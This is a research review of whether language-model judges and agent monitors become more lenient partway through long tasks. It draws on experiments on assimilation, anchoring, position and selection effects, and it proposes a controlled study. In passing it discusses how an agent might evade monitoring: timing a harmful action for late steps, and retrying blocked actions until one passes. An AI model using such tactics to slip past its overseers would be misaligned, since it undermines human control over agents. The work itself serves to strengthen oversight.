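# Do language model evaluators grow more lenient partway through multi-step tasks?

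## What it means for a language model judge to grow lenient

A *judge* is a language model that is given a piece of work and some instructions, and either scores the work or accepts or rejects it. Judges now do much of the checking of other language models' work. A developer might use one to rate a chatbot's answers, or to check whether a software agent is about to delete the wrong files. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

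Much of this judging happens while the work is still going on. An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. The ordered record of these steps is the agent's *trajectory*, and a judge that watches the steps and can flag or block them is a *monitor*. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users did this job at first, because the agent asked them by default to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", meaning that people kept clicking but stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a research preview in which a classifier model instead reviews each tool call (each request by the agent to run a command or another program) before it runs. In October 2026, the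 company was about to make this check the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

People who approve a long run of requests get careless. The language models that have taken over this job may have a similar weakness, so that a judge accepts an action at step forty that it would have rejected at the start of the task. If so, the end of a long task gets the weakest check, and an agent trying to do harm could wait until then to act.

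A model's parameters, the numbers set by its training, do not change while it reviews a task, so fatigue cannot make it more lenient. The same input gives the same distribution of verdicts no matter how many calls came before. If the judge's standard shifts between step 1 and step 40, the cause must be something in the text it receives, unless the provider has swapped the model in the meantime. No single experiment has yet tested the whole question, but researchers have tested parts of it, which differ mainly in what that text contains.

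### Five ways of judging in sequence

A language model judge can grade many items in one conversation, receiving the instructions once and then the items one after another. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, studied this arrangement with code samples, forum comments and meal descriptions, on the grounds that production systems often use it to save tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text). By the eleventh item, the conversation contains ten other items and their verdicts, none of which is relevant to grading the eleventh. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) presents a statistical model of such a batch that includes three influences unrelated to an item's quality: earlier verdicts, a "cold-start" effect on the first item, and a general strictness that varies from batch to batch. A steady increase in leniency from the first item to the last would be a further,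 separate influence.

When a judge reviews the successive steps of one task in a continuing conversation, rather than unrelated essays, its earlier verdicts are evidence about the later steps. If step 3 set up an equation correctly, step 4, which solves it, is more likely to be correct, so a judge that relies on its approval of step 3 may be reasoning well. It may also be carrying an early mistake forward. The question about multi-step tasks most literally describes this arrangement, but it is also the hardest to study because these two possibilities look alike from the outside.

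In some monitors, the software around the agent makes a new call to the judge for each action and supplies the record so far, so the judge has no continuing conversation. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), which concerns attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads, uses this design. Its auditor receives the initial context, the trajectory so far and one pending action, and must pass or block that action alone. The auditor should not block an action just because the record contains planted text, and it should pass a normal step in the middle of an attacked trajectory. Making a new call for each step removes most or all of the judge's earlier verdicts from its input. Some traces can remain, because a blocked agent will often try another route and the transcript shows the retry. The input also still gets longer with every step. A *fresh context* in the strict sense would hold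 only what the judge needs for the current item, and the growing transcript holds much more than that.

An agent can also review its own work, either in the same reply that produced it or in a later turn. The model's own actions then accumulate in the context, and its reviews may show self-attribution bias, which *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) defines as rating an action more favourably when the prompt presents it as the model's own.

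In the remaining arrangement, the judge gives a single verdict on a finished transcript. There is no series of verdicts that could drift, so "growing lenient" can only mean that a fault near the end of the transcript is less likely to lead to rejection than the same fault near the beginning. Much after-the-fact auditing of agents works this way, as does the scoring of agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the judge decides whether the agent completed the task.

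Working systems combine these arrangements. An agent may review its own plan, a monitor may then check each action with a fresh call, and a second judge may read the whole log overnight. An experiment on one arrangement is weak evidence about another until someone has checked that the judge sees the same text in both.

### Catch rate, false rejection rate and threshold

To tell whether a judge has become more lenient, we need both its *catch rate*, the share of faulty steps it rejects, and its *false rejection rate*, the share of sound steps it rejects. Neither is enough alone, because a judge that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate and one that accepts everything has a false rejection rate of 0. Youden's index, or J, is the catch rate minus the false rejection rate. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) uses it to score monitors of AI agents. J is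 0 when the judge rejects faulty and sound steps equally often, and 1 when it rejects every faulty step and no sound ones.

Suppose a judge starts a task by rejecting 80% of faulty steps and 20% of sound ones, and forty steps later it rejects only 60% of faulty steps. That drop alone does not show that the judge has grown lenient, because its rejection rate for sound steps may also have changed. If that rate has fallen to 8%, the judge has become easier to satisfy. If it has risen to 40%, the judge has become worse at telling good steps from bad ones, and calling it lenient would be a mistake because it now rejects twice as much sound work as before.

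| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | J | d′ | c | Accuracy if 1 step in 10 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Later, more lenient | 60% | 8% | 0.52 | 1.66 | 0.58 | 89% |
| Later, less discriminating | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0 | 60% |

The columns d′ and c come from signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use to study perception. Imagine that each step gives the judge some quantity of evidence that something is wrong. Sound steps mostly give little and faulty steps mostly give more, but the two distributions overlap, so no cut-off sorts them without error. The judge rejects whatever exceeds a *threshold*. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in units of their spread. The threshold's location, c, is measured from the midpoint between those centres. *Sensitivity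 or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard estimates, which for a judge that looks for faults are

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Because 80% of a normal distribution lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above its mean, z(0.80) is 0.84, and z(0.20) is −0.84. The judge at the start of the task therefore has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and a c of zero. For the lenient judge, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.08) is −1.41, so d′ is almost unchanged at 1.66, while c has risen to 0.58. The lenient judge separates the two kinds of step about as well as before, but it needs more evidence to reject one. For the judge that catches 60% and falsely rejects 40%, d′ falls to 0.51 and c stays at zero.

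*Leniency* in the strict sense is a shift of the threshold toward acceptance, which lowers both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. When rejection counts as a detection, a positive c means the judge is lenient. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* calls a positive c conservative because the model is slow to act, which for a judge means slow to reject. Elsewhere in the literature, a "conservative" judge is a harsh one.

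The table's last column shows accuracy because studies of judges report it most often. When one step in ten is faulty, the judge that has become more lenient scores higher than it did at the start, 89% against 80%, because most steps are sound and it now accepts more of them. Anyone who tracked accuracy alone would record the change as an improvement. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single accuracy score combines how well a judge can tell flawed work from correct work with how much doubt it requires before it rejects. The difference matters in practice because a new instruction or a lower cut-off can correct a threshold that has shifted, but can't restore a judge's ability to tell flawed work from correct work.

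J depends partly on where the threshold sits, so it fell from 0.60 to 0.52 in the lenient case even though discrimination hardly changed. Leniency alone can therefore explain a small decline in J along a trajectory, but usually not a large one.

The table also makes d′ look somewhat more reliable than it is. The formula assumes that the evidence from faulty steps and the evidence from sound steps are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes the alternative, in which the two spreads differ. Faulty steps plausibly vary more, since some faults are glaring and some are nearly invisible. If their spread is 1.5 times as large, a judge that relaxes its threshold enough to cut false rejections from 20% to 8% also lowers its catch rate from 80% to about 68%. The simple formula then gives a d′ of 1.87, up from 1.68, so the judge seems to have become better at telling faulty steps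 from sound ones when it has only become more lenient. Graded scores protect against this error. If the judge gives each step a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, the researcher can try every cut-off on the same scores and measure how well they rank faulty steps above sound ones, without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions.

Chen and colleagues found that some judges became harsher when they read more about how carefully an assistant had checked its work. They gave five models 19 restaurant recommendations to audit, each in a correct version and in a version that broke one of the user's requirements. They lengthened the account of the assistant's checking but kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed. Pooled together, the models caught 99.3% of the flawed versions with no account and 100% with the most detailed one, but they also rejected more of the correct versions.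 In the most susceptible model, these false rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while two frontier models from Anthropic barely changed. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the judges' threshold toward rejection. That is likely but not certain, because the catch rate had almost no room to rise. If the judges had instead become worse at telling correct versions from flawed ones, the figures would have been nearly the same.

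*Paranoid Monitors*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports a clear case of monitors losing the ability to tell malicious trajectories from harmless ones. In transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens from a bank-transfer task, standard monitors gave harmless trajectories higher suspicion scores, on average, than malicious ones, so a stricter threshold would not fix the problem.

A judge can also be lenient from the first step to the last. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of computer-use agents and found that they accepted about three failures for every success they rejected, or about two for the strongest judges. That ratio depends on how many failures the test set contains, but the study also found a large group of judges that recognised successes well and failures badly, a pattern that does not depend on the mix of successes and failures. These results are not evidence that a judge *grows* lenient,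 because a judge could apply the same overly low threshold at step 1 and step 40.

### Position in a sequence and position on the page

Answering the question requires evidence of a *position effect*, which is a change in the verdict on an identical item caused by the item's place in the sequence.

In the literature on judges, "position bias" nearly always means a preference for the first (or, less often, the second) of two answers compared side by side, rather than a change in leniency over the steps of a task. Zheng and colleagues measured it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showing a judge the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first both times in 75% of cases. The test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart,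 and a judge with no real preference has to choose on some other basis.

Zheng and colleagues used a simple remedy for that bias: they ran each comparison in both orders and declared a winner only when the same answer won twice. This does not work for a trajectory, because step 9 of a task usually depends on step 8, so nobody can swap them and ask again. The bias also isn't evidence of growing leniency, since a judge could easily prefer the first of two answers in one prompt without relaxing its standard by its thirtieth decision, or the reverse.

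### What else changes as a task goes on

In a log of real decisions, the approval rate will nearly always vary with the step number. Plotting one against the other is the obvious way to look for a position effect, but the plot will seldom isolate the judge's behavior, because so much else changes along with the step number.

Early steps tend to involve reading and setting up, while later ones commit the agent to a course of action, so they differ in difficulty and in the kinds of fault they can contain. By step 30 the transcript may include test results and error messages that did not exist at step 3, and a judge may rightly approve more readily because the tests have passed. The transcript also gets longer, which may make faults harder to find even if the judge's threshold for approval stays the same. Earlier verdicts may also make later ones more similar (assimilation) or more different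 (contrast). Han and colleagues point out that in natural trajectories, the length of what a monitor reviews varies with task difficulty and with the type and position of the error, so an observed change cannot be attributed to length alone.

The largest set of ratings that bears on position comes from *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026), in which GPT-5-mini rated 594,690 steps from solutions to mathematics problems as sound or unsound, with the earlier steps of the same solution in the prompt. *LUCID* divides each solution into fifths and compares the model's ratings with human labels. GPT-5-mini grew much stricter as the solutions went on, calling 92.4% of steps sound in the first fifth and 59.9% in the last. The share of steps that the human labels marked as sound stayed between 89.7% and 92.3% throughout. The model's share minus the human share was +2.7 percentage points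 in the first fifth, then −4.0, −10.4, −17.2 and −32.2 in the following fifths.

It is unclear whether position caused this. Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, which are the accumulated context, confusion between the soundness of a late step and the correctness of the final answer, and the greater length and complexity of late steps. A change in the mix of step types cannot fully explain the gap, because it widens within every type. For computations it goes from −2.5 points in the first fifth to −34.4 in the last, and even for setup steps, which the model rates best, it goes from +2.6 to −12.0. Step length cannot fully explain it either. The model underrated steps of more than 200 characters by about 30 points, but even if all of the roughly 18,000 such steps fell in the last fifth, they would make up 37% of it and account for about 11 of the 32 points. Confusion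 with the final answer's correctness is harder to rule out. The model underrated late restatements, such as "Thus the answer is 42", the most, by 43.9 points. A judge that rates the answer as doubtful will reject that line even if it follows perfectly from the one before. The data cannot separate the effect of accumulated context from that of difficulty, because no step appears at two different positions.

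Another reason for caution is that GPT-5-mini barely distinguished unsound steps from sound ones. On a sample of 1,000 steps, the accuracy and error-detection scores that Murugaboopathy and colleagues report imply that it rejected 18 of 84 unsound steps (21%) and 144 of 916 sound ones (16%), for a J of about 0.06. The labels may be partly responsible, since the study counted steps that human annotators had marked "neutral" as unsound. Still, a judge that hardly separates the two classes can become more lenient or harsher with little connection to actual faults, and such a shift may not carry over to a judge that separates them well.

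Selection is the subtlest of the things that change with position, because it can produce a trend even when neither the judge nor any single agent changes. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 runs and ends a run as soon as it rejects a step. In 200 of the runs the agent is careless, and every step has a 50% chance of being rejected. In the other 800 the agent is careful, and every step has a 5% chance of being rejected.

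| Step | Careless runs still going | Careful runs still going | Steps approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 860 of 1,000 | 86% |
| 2 | 100 | 760 | 772 of 860 | 90% |
| 3 | 50 | 722 | 711 of 772 | 92% |

The approval rate rises at every step and would keep rising toward 95%, the rate for careful agents, because the monitor has been removing the careless agents and the remaining runs deserve their approvals. A manager who looked at the last column would wrongly conclude that the monitor was becoming more lenient.

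A monitor's catch rate can fall during a task without the monitor growing more lenient, even though the rate counts only faulty steps. Suppose 200 runs each contain a flaw that persists from step to step, and a run ends when the monitor catches its flaw. In 100 runs the flaw is obvious, and the monitor catches it 90% of the time at each step. In the other 100 it is subtle, and the monitor catches it 30% of the time. At step 1 the monitor catches 120 of the 200 flaws, or 60%. That leaves 10 runs with an obvious flaw and 70 with a subtle one, so at step 2 it catches 30 of 80, or 37.5%. At step 3 the rate is about 31%. Although the monitor applies the same standard throughout, the rate falls because a growing share of the remaining flaws are subtle.

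Some systems let a run continue after a rejection, so selection can also arise from repeated attempts. In Claude Code's auto mode, according to Anthropic, the check blocks a risky action and Claude looks for another route. If a monitor catches a given kind of faulty action 80% of the time and its verdicts are independent, an agent that tries three variants will get at least one through in 49% of cases (1 − 0.8³). When the log shows two rejections followed by an approval, the monitor may seem to have grown more lenient, but repeated attempts alone can produce that sequence even if its catch rate stays constant.

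### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test must put the same step at different positions in a task and keep everything else the same. It needs steps whose soundness does not depend on what came before, because a step that is right at position 3 and wrong at position 30 is two different test items. Suitable faulty steps include a payment to an account the user never mentioned and a command that switches off a firewall. Each faulty step also needs a sound version that differs in one detail, so that the test measures the judge's false rejection rate as well as its catch rate. Han and colleagues built such pairs for a related purpose.

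The experimenter would then place each step early, midway and late in a trajectory and separately vary the factors that normally change with position. One is the record of earlier verdicts, which could be mostly approvals, mostly rejections, an even mixture or absent. Another is length, which can vary independently of the number of verdicts because routine output lengthens a transcript without adding decisions, while terse steps fit many decisions into a short one. The experimenter should also vary a statement of how much of the task remains, because otherwise a judge that is lenient about the last step could be mistaken for one that grows more lenient over time. To avoid reintroducing selection, the experimenter has to write the earlier verdicts into the conversation and continue the run after a rejection.

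A model may treat verdicts written into its history differently from verdicts it reached itself, so a second version of the experiment should let the judge produce its own history and then insert the test step. The surrounding steps should also be shuffled separately for each batch, within whatever limits the task allows. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* warns that reusing a single random order for every batch leaves order effects in the results, however many batches there are.

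Such a study would be modest in size. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, at the usual significance level and power, takes about 290 faulty steps per condition. Three places, four kinds of verdict history and two lengths make 24 conditions, which require roughly 7,000 faulty steps and as many sound ones, or about 14,000 calls for each judge. Varying the statement about remaining work would double that. Temkit made 84,088 calls across twelve models, apparently on a small budget.

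Results would have to be reported separately for each model. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) lengthened agent trajectories from 2 turns to 64 and found that the average performance of seven monitors declined smoothly, though no individual monitor followed that pattern. Some continued to perform well, while two that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop. An average over judges could similarly show no position effect if half the judges grew more lenient and half grew stricter.

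As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study of this kind. The closest experiment is Temkit's, which has the same item judged alone and after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that lean one way or the other. But the items are unrelated to one another, and more verdicts always mean more text. Murugaboopathy and colleagues use a large number of steps from real solutions, but no step appears in two places. The length experiment in *The Oversight Gap* collects only one judgement per transcript, so it has no verdict history to vary. We therefore have to infer whether a judge's standard loosens partway through a task from experiments that each hold one part of the situation constant. The inference is only as good as the match between those parts and the text that a working monitor receives.

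## Agreement with a run of earlier verdicts

Language models tend to continue patterns in the text they receive. If a judge's conversation already contains nineteen verdicts, most of them approvals, those approvals may make it more likely to approve the twentieth step. This is *assimilation*, in which a verdict moves toward the verdicts before it. A run of rejections would likewise pull the next verdict toward rejection. But most steps in most tasks are sound, so in practice a judge's history usually consists mainly of approvals, and assimilation would then make the judge more lenient.

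Assimilation is easy to confuse with sycophancy and anchoring. In *sycophancy*, a model agrees with an opinion the user has expressed, but a judge can assimilate when the user has expressed none. In *anchoring*, an estimate moves toward a number the model has recently seen, even an irrelevant one, but a run of plain approvals contains no number. Assimilation is harder to distinguish from anchoring when judges give scores, because an earlier score of 2 out of 5 is both a number and an unfavourable verdict.

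### The AMEL experiment

Temkit's study of "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments" tests for assimilation most directly. Twelve models judged whether a piece of code was production-ready, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was a healthy choice, and "yes" was always the approving answer. Each question had 21 test items, with seven clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline. The models judged the items alone and after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers about other items of the same type. The answers in a history were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Temkit prepared the histories in advance and made every verdict in them correct, so a mostly-"no" history consisted mostly of bad items. Temkit ran each combination ten times because a model's answers vary between runs.

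The study measures the effect with a bias score:

bias score = P(target answer, with history) − P(target answer, without history)

The target answer is "yes" when the history is mostly "yes", and "no" when it is mostly "no" or evenly split. The average score was −0.054, which Temkit describes as a shift of about five percentage points in the probability of a "no".

In 15.3% of the study's cells (a cell is one model judging one item after one kind and length of history), the majority answer over ten runs differed from the majority answer without a history. Chance produces some of these flips, since a model whose answers on an item are split can easily give six "yes" answers in one set of ten and four in the next, but it probably doesn't produce most of them. In 88% of the cells with enough readable answers, the model had given the same answer every time it judged the item without a history.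 Even if half of the remaining 12% flipped by chance, that would account for only 6% of cells.

The shift was about twice as large on items that the model was unsure about. Temkit measured uncertainty by how much a model's ten answers varied when it saw the item alone. This was a better guide than the "borderline" label, because the models gave unanimous answers in 79% of the cells with borderline items. The average shift was −0.36 standard deviations for the most uncertain cases and −0.15 for the unanimous ones. Judgments of clearly bad items hardly changed. Regression coefficients in an earlier version of the study imply that they shifted by less than half a point after even and mostly-"yes" histories, so there is no sign that a history led judges to accept blatant faults. The study provides little evidence about subtle faults, because it treats "yes" as the correct answer for every borderline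 item.

About 7% of the responses contained no readable "yes" or "no". Counting each of these as the answer that most weakens the result would shrink the average shift from −0.17 standard deviations to −0.025, and counting each as the opposite answer would increase it to −0.32. The average stays negative in both cases, but its size is less certain than one might expect from 84,088 calls.

The shift did not grow with the length of the history. Five earlier verdicts had about the same effect as fifty, and the correlation between length and bias score was close to zero. No history was shorter than five verdicts, so the full effect might appear after one verdict or only after five.

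A control experiment suggests that earlier judgments affect a model's verdicts more than other earlier text does. Temkit replaced the 50 earlier judgments with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France, and gave two small models the code samples again. GPT-4.1 Nano's bias score went from −0.30 after an even history of judgments to −0.05 after the factual questions, which is not significantly different from zero. Llama 3.2 3B's score went from −0.45 to −0.18, so some of that model's shift came from having any earlier conversation.

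In another follow-up, Temkit placed five turns that leaned toward "no" at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end, or spread through it. The other 45 turns were an even mixture. The same two models' average scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 respectively, from which Temkit concludes that any five skewed turns are enough, wherever they fall. The control experiment undermines that conclusion, because after 50 evenly mixed turns the models scored −0.30 and −0.45 on the same code samples, an average of about −0.38. The five skewed turns therefore had no detectable effect, and the experiment cannot show whether a recent run of rejections matters more than an old one.

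All these histories were artificial. Temkit also tested histories that the judges created themselves, by having three models judge all 21 items of a domain in one conversation. With the clearly good items first, the borderline ones next and the clearly bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by position 14. Because the items get worse, a judge with a stable standard would show the same rise, though Temkit attributes it to the build-up of the model's own answers. If positions count from 0, as they do in the placement experiment, the clearly bad items begin at position 14. Averaged over the whole sequence, the answers did not differ significantly from those the models gave when they judged each item alone.

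When good and bad items alternated, the answers differed from those given alone by −0.46 standard deviations but showed no significant trend with position. This fits an early shift followed by a plateau, but the lack of a significant trend is weak evidence against a slow drift. With only 21 positions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.43 to be statistically significant.

### Whether the histories made judges lenient or strict

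The study defines its bias score so that a negative score after a mostly-"no" history means "no" became *less* likely. Temkit instead interprets negative scores as movement toward "no", and concludes that judges conform to a run of rejections and that even a balanced history makes them more critical.

| Answers in the history | Approximate bias score | Meaning by the definition | Temkit's interpretation |
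|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.11 | 11 points more "yes" | 11 points more "no" |
| Even split | −0.10 | 10 points more "yes" | 10 points more "no" |
| 90% "yes" | +0.05 | 5 points more "yes" | 5 points more "yes" |

The headline figure of five points is the average of these three scores. On either reading, the scores move in opposite directions or use opposite scales, so their average does not show the size of any one effect.

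The study's other measurements favour the definition. In a test on the code samples, Temkit recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano would begin its answer with "Yes". It was 0.13 without a history and rose after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories. If the model answered "yes" only about 13% of the time to begin with, its score of −0.30 after an even history cannot easily mean a 30-point fall in "yes" answers, but it could mean a 30-point rise. The probability of the first word and the share of final answers need not match exactly, but they would have to differ greatly for the score to mean a fall.

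The summary released with the code describes an earlier version with 11 models and repeats the claim that judges move toward the prevailing answer. Temkit's data files record the type of history and the model's answer for each call, so counting the "yes" answers under each type of history would show whether the claim is true.

If the definition is right, a judge in the middle of a conversation is more lenient than one starting fresh, whatever its earlier verdicts were. The increase in leniency is smallest after a run of approvals, so this would not be assimilation. If Temkit's interpretation is right, approvals make a judge more lenient, while rejections and equal mixtures of the two make it stricter. For a monitor that has rejected half the steps so far, the definition predicts about ten points too many approvals, and Temkit's interpretation predicts about ten too few.

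Both readings imply that a history of 90% approvals, the one most like a working monitor's, makes a "yes" about five points more likely than a fresh start does. A figure caption in the study describes the score as the change in the probability of "no" for every history, which would reverse this result too. The first-word probabilities contradict the caption, though only for one model.

A history of earlier verdicts might pull judges toward approving or only toward the word "yes". The difference matters because many monitors ask whether an action is harmful, so a pull toward "yes" would make them stricter. Temkit tried to separate the two effects by asking GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B "Should this code be rejected?" about the same samples. The models appeared to respond differently, but with 21 items each, neither result was statistically significant.

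Clearer evidence of leniency comes from *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which compares judges that decide each criterion of a marking scheme in a separate call with judges that decide them all in one. Judging the criteria together made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, more likely to mark them as met, whether or not they actually were. The false rejection rate and the catch rate therefore both fell, which is leniency in the strict sense. The size of the shift varied with the criterion's place in the list, and the effects were smaller on a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B. The earlier verdicts may not be the cause, since a judge that decides the criteria together also has all their wording in its context. A shared context also doesn't always produce agreement. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* found signs of contrast, the opposite effect, in batches of research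 proposals.

### Past outcomes and past facts

In Temkit's histories, the verdicts and the items always changed together. A history with 90% "no" answers also contained mostly bad code, and after ten samples full of security holes, a borderline sample may look good by comparison. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of earlier verdicts from that of earlier items in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*.

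Yao and colleagues studied a language model that decides requests for refunds, warranty repairs and insurance payments under a written policy. The software shows the model three similar past cases, each with its facts and recorded outcome. The 65 requests were close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in 25% to 75% of trial decisions when it saw no past cases. The past cases were near-copies of the request, with a few details changed so that the policy clearly called for approval or denial. The researchers could therefore change the recorded outcomes without changing the facts, or the reverse.

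In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment ran out after about ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved it three out of six times. In two other conditions, DeepSeek also saw three past complaints that deserved denial, such as one from guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour. It never approved the request in six tries when the record showed those complaints as denied, and approved it all six times when the record showed them as approved. The facts of the past cases were the same in both conditions.

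Across all the requests, DeepSeek's approval rates were as follows. Without any past cases, the rate was 51.5%.

| Outcome recorded on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| No outcome shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded outcomes from denial to approval raised the approval rate by an average of 39.1 points across the two types of past case, a large assimilation effect. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With no outcomes shown, DeepSeek approved fewer requests next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial. For example, having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to having no running water. Yao and colleagues point out that this may be a bias, in which strong cases raise the standard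 for the next one, or an inference about what the present request lacks. Their results fit both explanations.

For a judge partway through a task, the combinations of deserved and received verdicts are more informative than the averages. Correct past approvals lowered DeepSeek's approval rate on close calls from 51.5% to 40.0%, while mistaken ones raised it to 76.7%. If agents' actions work the same way, a long clean record does little to distort the next verdict, but faults that the judge has already let through make similar faults look acceptable.

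Four of the seven models tested shifted their verdicts toward the recorded outcomes. With the same past cases, the shift was 28.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23.3 for GPT-6 Luna and 11.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Yao and colleagues detected no such shift in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and with a second set of past cases Sol moved 7.9 points away from the recorded outcomes. But an average near zero can hide shifts in both directions. With the second set, for example, recorded approvals raised Opus's approval rate on 11 requests and lowered it on 20.

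Earlier outcomes had little influence on the larger models' verdicts, but the facts of the past cases moved all six Claude and GPT models by 13 to 41 points, and moved Sol by as much as any of them. This is evidence against the explanation that the larger models resisted earlier outcomes because requests that were close calls for DeepSeek were easy for them. The results give some reason to expect less assimilation from the strongest current judges than from cheap ones, which matters because a monitor that checks every step is often a cheap model.

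Past outcomes had much less effect when the cases were less similar. When Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek past cases built from a *different* request under the same policy, the effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Successive steps in an agent's work usually differ at least that much. Reading a file and sending an email have little in common, so approving the first should have little effect on the verdict on the second. Assimilation is more likely when an agent repeats nearly the same action many times, such as deleting one folder after another, or when it varies an action that the judge has already allowed.

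The pull varied little, from 40.8 to 46.3 points, whether the past cases came as a user message, the model's own earlier message or tool output. Self-attribution bias is a separate question because it depends on whose work the judge believes it is rating.

Reasoning in writing before answering reduced the pull on DeepSeek from 55.1 points to 37.5. Instructions also reduced the pull only partly. Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the outcome reduced it from 39.0 points to 21.8, while telling the model not to rely on past decisions reduced it to 29.1. Yao and colleagues also used a keyword search to choose the past cases from a database and reversed every outcome recorded in the database. DeepSeek's decisions moved 24.9 points toward the false outcomes, so errors in a record of past decisions can carry over into new ones.

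*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that example verdicts in a judge's instructions have a similar effect, mainly toward acceptance. When most of the examples were "yes", the judge's acceptance rate was about 27 percentage points higher on one group of questions about videos and 16 points higher on another. Its agreement with human raters was no better than when the examples were balanced, so the extra acceptances did not correct an overly strict judge. But the result depends on a single set of skewed examples. Without that set, the link between the share of "yes" examples and the acceptance rate disappears on one group of questions and reverses on the other.

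### Earlier scores

Judges that give grades instead of yes-or-no verdicts can also see earlier grades, particularly when an agent revises its work until it passes. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier grade affects the next one. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In another, it also described the text as a revision, and in a third it added an attempt number and a prior score. This score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text. Each model graded each text 100 times per condition at each of four randomness settings.

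Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw a prior score, and the eighth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no clear change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, 0.71 points, followed by GPT-4.1 with 0.41. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 for GPT-4.1. The effect averaged 0.05 points for code review, compared with about 0.3 for creative writing, factual answers and summaries.

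This is a shift toward strictness, but the texts were of moderate to good quality and every prior score was a failing one, so a pull toward the prior could only lower the grades. Kapetanovic and colleagues chose failing scores because accepted work does not normally return for another round. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether a high earlier score would make a judge lenient. It does suggest that an agent retrying a rejected step may face a stricter judge if the record shows the earlier rejection. The attempt number may have caused part of the effect, since it appeared only alongside the prior score.

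The size of the prior score sometimes hardly mattered. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave the text an average of 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also supplied a prior score. The probability that the model's score would start with the digit 5 fell from 0.93 to almost zero, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. A sign of earlier failure was enough to lower the score, much as five verdicts were enough to have an effect in Temkit's experiment. On a summarization task, however, the size did matter, and each additional point of prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by 0.27 points.

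Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested earlier labels, using 441 real messages that a company had checked for prohibited content. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it judged the messages without the old label, but only 11.3% when it saw the label. The researchers then attached a wrong label to messages that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these correctly on its own, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of them when it was shown. The published totals do not separate mistakes that let prohibited messages through from mistakes that blocked acceptable ones. A warning to disregard earlier labels prevented the average loss of accuracy in this test, but a similar warning about earlier scores did not reduce the drop on the summarization task.

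An earlier verdict can still sway a judge that is able to check the facts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with tools examined the same database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also seen a false verdict from a preliminary screening, and here too the earlier verdict made the judge stricter. It gave the run 0.70 and failed it, while the other judge gave it 0.99.

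### An early shift and gradual loosening

If a judge's earlier verdicts reach their full effect on it after five verdicts, the judge does not grow gradually more lenient over a long task. Its standard may change after the opening steps, but it then treats step 8 and step 48 the same. An agent trying to get a harmful action approved would gain nothing by waiting those forty steps. Someone comparing only the first and last steps could still find a real difference and mistake it for a gradual increase in leniency.

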